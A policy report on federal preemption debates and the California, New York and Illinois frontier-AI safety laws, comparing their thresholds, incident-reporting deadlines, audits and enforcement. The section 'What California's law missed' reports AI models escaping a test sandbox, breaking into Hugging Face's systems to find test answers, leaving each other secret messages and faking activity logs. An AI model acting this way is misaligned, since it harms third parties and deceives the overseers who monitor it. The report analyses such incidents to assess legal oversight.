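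In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks and admit outside auditors every six months, twice as often as SB 1047 would have required, and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models with their developers' agreement, would have received $300 million over three years. The proposal would therefore have replaced state safety rules with federal ones, which is very different from what the first claim predicts. But the federal transparency and audit duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, and in the meantime the states could not have responded to new dangers.

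Reaction to the draft was mostly hostile. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats, and 203 state lawmakers also protested. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, complained that the draft would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but didn't think this justified preemption. Anthropic wanted any preemption to be read narrowly, with doubtful cases decided in favour of the states.

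Obernolte and Trahan split most of the draft into 11 smaller bills because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that these bills passed the House Science Committee but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would have barred states from putting new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left in place state laws on deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on state purchasing.

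On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with floor preemption, which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

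Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as the June draft did. A state could keep a 72-hour deadline but not a 30-day one. But a state might require faster reports and no audits, while the federal law required audits. If courts compared the laws one duty at a time, developers would have to meet the state's deadline and the federal audit requirement. If courts compared whole laws, they would have to decide whether faster reports made up for the missing audits. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

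A federal minimum would stop states from competing for frontier developers by offering rules weaker than the national standard. California could still set stricter rules, so industry groups that want uniformity would get only part of it.

### Divisions inside both parties

The White House, Cruz and investors such as Sacks have led the Republican push for preemption. In 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium. After the executive order, Ron DeSantis insisted that Florida would keep regulating AI, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon criticised the order. State legislators such as Doug Fiefia of Utah and groups such as the Institute for Family Studies also oppose broad preemption.

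These Republicans object to preemption for different reasons. Blackburn led the vote against the moratorium in 2025, but in March 2026 she drafted her own preemption bill, with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. She had objected to overriding state laws without replacing them. DeSantis and Fiefia object to taking the decision away from the states, so a better federal bill may not win them over.

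Many Democrats want a federal AI law but disagree about what the states should give up for it. Two other House Democrats joined Trahan in presenting the June draft. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington supports a uniform federal standard, and Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, has urged the House to pass Obernolte's legislation. But the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the June draft as a basis for talks, and its co-chair Valerie Foushee opposed preempting the states at all. Attorneys general were less divided, and in September a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

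Preemption has therefore not followed party lines in Congress so far, but the Trump administration's methods have followed them more closely. Both of its known court filings concerned states with Democratic attorneys general. In Utah and Florida, it lobbied Republican leaders privately, and the bills it opposed died. Democratic governors in New York, Illinois and Connecticut signed AI laws after the executive order.

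This pattern suggests another way red and blue states could split. A Republican president has more influence over legislators in his own party, so his opposition can keep safety laws out of Republican states while Democratic states go on passing them. The evidence so far is only a handful of bills.

### One national rule or state authority

The best safety argument for a national rule is that an AI catastrophe would cross state lines, and even Revesz accepted interstate harm as a reason for federal action. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and the economies of scale Swire described. The democratic argument is that if California's market is large enough to set terms for every developer, Texans live under safety rules made by legislators they can't vote out.

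Supporters also make an economic case. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Jung adds that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from assumed faster AI adoption, so the estimate shows little about the cost of frontier-safety rules. These arguments support a national law with real duties much better than they support a moratorium, which would have left nobody to handle cross-border dangers.

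The strongest argument for state authority is that Congress failed to write rules for frontier models and three states did. State laws also provide a backup when federal rules are weak or the administration doesn't enforce them. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A court still has to decide whether the allegation is true, but a state with no authority over how companies build models might not have been able to bring such a case.

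Fiefia also told the panel on 1 December that three years is "a lifetime in AI", so even a temporary freeze could outlast several generations of models. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argued there that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that ordinary conflict rules could deal with direct contradictions between state and federal law. This would meet much of the case for national action while keeping the states as a backup. It would do less for a small company facing many different state laws on chatbots or hiring software. Even if the laws don't contradict each other and the company can comply with them all, each one adds to its costs.

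### The position in December 2026

Federal pressure has helped narrow Colorado's discrimination law and stop Utah's frontier bill, but the three state frontier laws still stand. Ball's draft responded directly to SB 1047, whereas the leading House bill in late 2026 would make safety plans, incident reports and audits a national minimum. The state laws may have made federal safety rules more likely, though Congress has not passed any.

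The new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both houses. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats will have, so a law with floor preemption would need some Republican support. It would probably also need the signature of Trump, who wants to override state AI laws. In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, with a Texas Republican among its three chairs. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to Utah's legislature in 2027. If the White House opposes the bill again, it will have to persuade Republican legislators who have seen Fiefia win a primary after defying the White House.

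## What the state laws require of developers and whether the differences affect safety

While Congress debates a national minimum, three state laws cover frontier developers. California's is in force, and New York's and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws are similar enough that a developer could probably meet most of their publishing duties with one set of documents. All three share a gap in incident reporting that may matter more for safety than their differences. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, and California officials said the incident fell below their law's reporting threshold. New York and Illinois had already copied the definition those officials were applying.

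### Three laws built on one text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about that risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, the same threshold Utah's HB 286 later used. The company chooses its own methods but must follow them.

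When it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold have to publish only basic facts about their models, though they too must report serious incidents. SB 53 leaves out most of what made SB 1047 contentious, including the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

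New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, often repeats SB 53 word for word. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests that Hochul preferred California's approach because industry was less likely to fight it.

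Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It uses California's definitions and New York's faster deadline for reporting incidents, and adds a yearly outside audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Threshold for main duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
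| Main duties | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risk, whistleblower protection | Same, without whistleblower protection; also a filing every two years and a fee | Same as California; also a yearly filing, a fee and a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief |
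| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Open models | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Same | Same |
| Out-of-state developers | No exemption | Included if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | No exemption; must file before developing, deploying or operating a model in Illinois |

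None of these differences forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. New York requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail" and California does not, but a detailed framework satisfies both. California and Illinois stop their cities from adding rules on frontier models.

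A company that failed to report an incident to any of the three states could owe a combined $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. Even $7 million is only 1.4 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that could owe it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a national standard or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. On frontier safety, the text of the laws supports the first view, since only the audit requirement adds much work for developers.

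The laws could still diverge. New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature. A Michigan bill would base its threshold on a developer's computing spending and make incident reporting voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies.

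The number of developers covered by the shared threshold is also uncertain. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that put only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number was probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train a model, and outsiders can't estimate it for every model. Officials in all three states have the same difficulty. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify a threshold when it recommends changes.

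### Open models under the new laws

In all three states, developers that publish their model weights have the same duties as those that don't. The laws avoid most of the problems that critics found in SB 1047. Developers must describe their cybersecurity only for unreleased weights, and they need not be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. Someone who fine-tunes a published model is probably not a frontier developer unless they use more than 10^26 operations themselves.

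An earlier version of the RAISE Act would also have covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's outputs. CSIS links that clause to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model released in January 2025. The clause is not in the final act.

A company that publishes weights therefore takes on little extra legal risk, which weakens the prediction that frontier-safety laws would stop open releases. For the same reason, the laws do little about the irreversible harm that worried Yoshua Bengio. A developer must report the incidents it discovers, but it can't observe what people do with downloaded copies, so states will probably learn less about misuse of open models than of closed ones.

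### Outside audits

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's framework section, which requires the company, among other things, to follow its own framework. Nobody has to test whether the model is safe. A company could pass the audit with a dangerous model if it had promised very little, and might fail with a safer model if its promises were ambitious.

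California has been more hesitant to require audits. CSIS reports that legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but removed the requirement before the final vote. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that support auditing without requiring frontier developers to pay for it. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

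Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will oversee "independent verification organizations", which developers may use voluntarily. The California State Senate's announcement gives the starting date as 1 January. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a new commission to write the standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AB 1405 deals with the auditors' conduct. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version that set minimum standards for any AI audit under a state statute.

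California's and Illinois's approaches could complement each other. Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and California, where most of the companies they will examine are located, is about to start registering auditors. But Illinois does not have to accept California's list and could adopt different standards.

### What California's law missed

The incident that tested SB 53 began during a safety test in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safety filters and cut them off from the internet, except through a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools,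 after reasoning that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

SB 53 counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- actual harm from one of the catastrophes that the law defines
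- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

The break-in caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold.

The fourth category makes this less clear. KQED reports that the law excludes safety tests like OpenAI's, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The state could still have concluded that this behavior didn't materially increase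 the risk of catastrophe, a standard that officials and companies could easily interpret differently.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's within days, and those didn't trigger California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned about these events because the companies chose to disclose them. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident, but he was defending his own bill, which no court or agency ever had to interpret.

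According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 with rules that go beyond reporting. This is some evidence against the theory that strict states drive developers away. A large company may want stricter rules partly because its smaller rivals would find them harder to meet, but it is unlikely to ask for rules that would make it leave.

### Promises, whistleblowers and enforcement

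SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders can make such accusations because the commitments are public, but only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek a penalty. His November lawsuit against OpenAI shows that his office is willing to act against a leading developer.

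SB 53 also lets a company weaken its commitments if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or dropped commitments to pause development near certain danger levels. The legislature noted that before the law, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the frameworks' existence is poor evidence that SB 53 changed what companies do.

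California's act protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrower eligibility to late amendments. New York's act has no whistleblower protection, though Phillips-Robins and Singer think that state's general whistleblower law may apply.

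State officials also have to understand what they receive. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California's law nor New York's includes guidance on how to analyse an incident report or a summary of internal risks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) urge California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California has since gained some of this expertise, as one of the paper's writers has joined its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

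### One incident, worked through

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a San Francisco developer learns that it has lost control of a model it sells nationwide. The model has disrupted equipment at a hospital in Houston and injured two patients. A loss of control that causes injury is a critical safety incident in all three states.

| Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A suitable authority, probably one in Texas, if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March |
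| The AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |
| The governments of Texas and the other 46 states, under these laws | No deadline |

California, the developer's home state, can be the last state to receive a report. The company will already have written one for New York and Illinois by Thursday and could send it to California the same day, but these laws don't require it to.

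If the danger has passed, Texas officials have no right to a report under any of the three laws. They would probably learn of it from the hospital, the company or the press. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which would include Texas. The California and Illinois laws name the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" as recipients, and the latter most likely means each state's own agencies.

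All three states keep incident reports out of public records and publish only anonymised summaries. California and New York would include this incident in their January 2028 summaries, and Illinois in its January 2029 summary. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported there.

Which states the developer must tell depends on the details of the example. If the model were unreleased and ran only on computers in California, New York's act might not apply, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York. If the model had broken into the hospital's records without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell any of the three states.

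### Ways that differences between states could reduce safety

In the Houston example, three states receive nearly the same report because their laws ask for almost identical details. Each agency would therefore have a full account of the incident, although critics worry that separate reporting systems will scatter such information among agencies. That risk is more serious for unreleased models, where the laws differ in what they cover, and for warnings to the other 47 states. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists a network through which states already exchange information about cyberattacks, but none of the three laws requires officials to use it for AI incidents.

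Moving to another state would not be enough to escape California's or New York's law. SB 53 applies to developers wherever they are based, and a company could avoid New York's act only by not developing, offering or running the model there. CCIA, the technology trade group, warned in a comparison of the two states' bills that badly designed rules would "propel innovation elsewhere", but withdrawing from New York would be a lot to give up to avoid publishing a framework and paying a fee.

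Another fear is that compliance will take up time that staff could have spent on safety. Little of this work appears to be duplicated. A company may include the required disclosures about a new model in a larger document, such as the system card that many developers already release. Beyond California's requirements, New York mainly adds a filing, a fee and a shorter deadline. The Illinois audit will take more effort, and some of the people answering the auditor's questions will be safety researchers. This is a judgement from the wording of the laws, since the audits don't start until 2028 and nobody can yet measure how much time they take.

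CCIA's $600 billion estimate for preemption doesn't help settle the question, because most of it is tax revenue, which doesn't measure what developers spend on compliance. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the main duties for frontier AI fall on a handful of companies.

If ten developers each employed 50 people to comply with the three frontier laws, at $500,000 a year per person, they would spend $250 million a year, or $2.5 billion over ten years. That is less than half a per cent of CCIA's $600 billion figure. These inputs are deliberately high guesses. Compliance costs and federal revenue are also different quantities, but frontier laws could account for much of the $600 billion only if their indirect effects were very large.

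The state laws contain no shutdown power, so no state official could use them to order a dangerous model offline across the country in an emergency. Their remedies are mostly fines. Repealing these laws wouldn't fix this weakness, which comes from the lack of a federal law. The federal government can sometimes act without a new statute. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations that include ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies. Because most leading developers are in California, a power to act there could have national effects.

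The claim that state variation weakens America's standing abroad has the least support. European rules are broader than any of the state laws. CSIS notes that the European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and that its code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. European officials might therefore learn of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even when Californian officials had no right to a report. This difference exists because the American laws require so little, and it would remain even if all three state laws were identical. CSIS expects federal adoption of the states' ideas to increase trust in American technology.

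Rules could also change when party control changes. This hasn't happened to a frontier law yet, because Democrats have governed all three states since the laws passed and the oldest is little more than a year old. The nearest example is federal: President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The three states later wrote the same threshold into statutes, which a new governor can't repeal alone.

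### Ways that differences between states could raise safety

Publishing duties have effects across the country because anyone in Oklahoma, for example, can read a framework that a company posts online to comply with California's SB 53. Vogel's California effect therefore occurs almost automatically for disclosure. The benefit is limited to what the law adds to companies' voluntary practice in 2025, mainly a penalty for breaking their promises and a duty to explain changes to those promises.

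State laws have also provided some protection while Congress hasn't acted. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that mislead the public about catastrophic risk. All three states would let companies follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents if Congress or an agency created one. Illinois would accept the federal standard only if it also required outside audits, so a reporting rule alone would not qualify. Congress could still preempt the Illinois law altogether.

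The best-supported benefit is that states copy from one another's laws. New York took most of its text from California, and Illinois took its filing requirement from New York. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed while those closer to industry practice became law. It attributes much of the similarity between American and European rules to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in each debate.

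However, the states have mostly copied untested text. Hochul agreed to adopt California's approach before SB 53 had taken effect, so New York could not have known how it worked. Illinois sent its bill to Pritzker on 26 June 2026, less than a month before OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. All three states now define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, so all three laws may fail to cover the next model escape in which nobody is hurt.

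A single national law written in 2025 would probably have had the same gap, and only Congress could have closed it. With three separate laws, one state can change its definition and make developers report such escapes, even if the other two do nothing. New York may not need new legislation to do this, because its office can require additional reports if it decides they would help safety and transparency.
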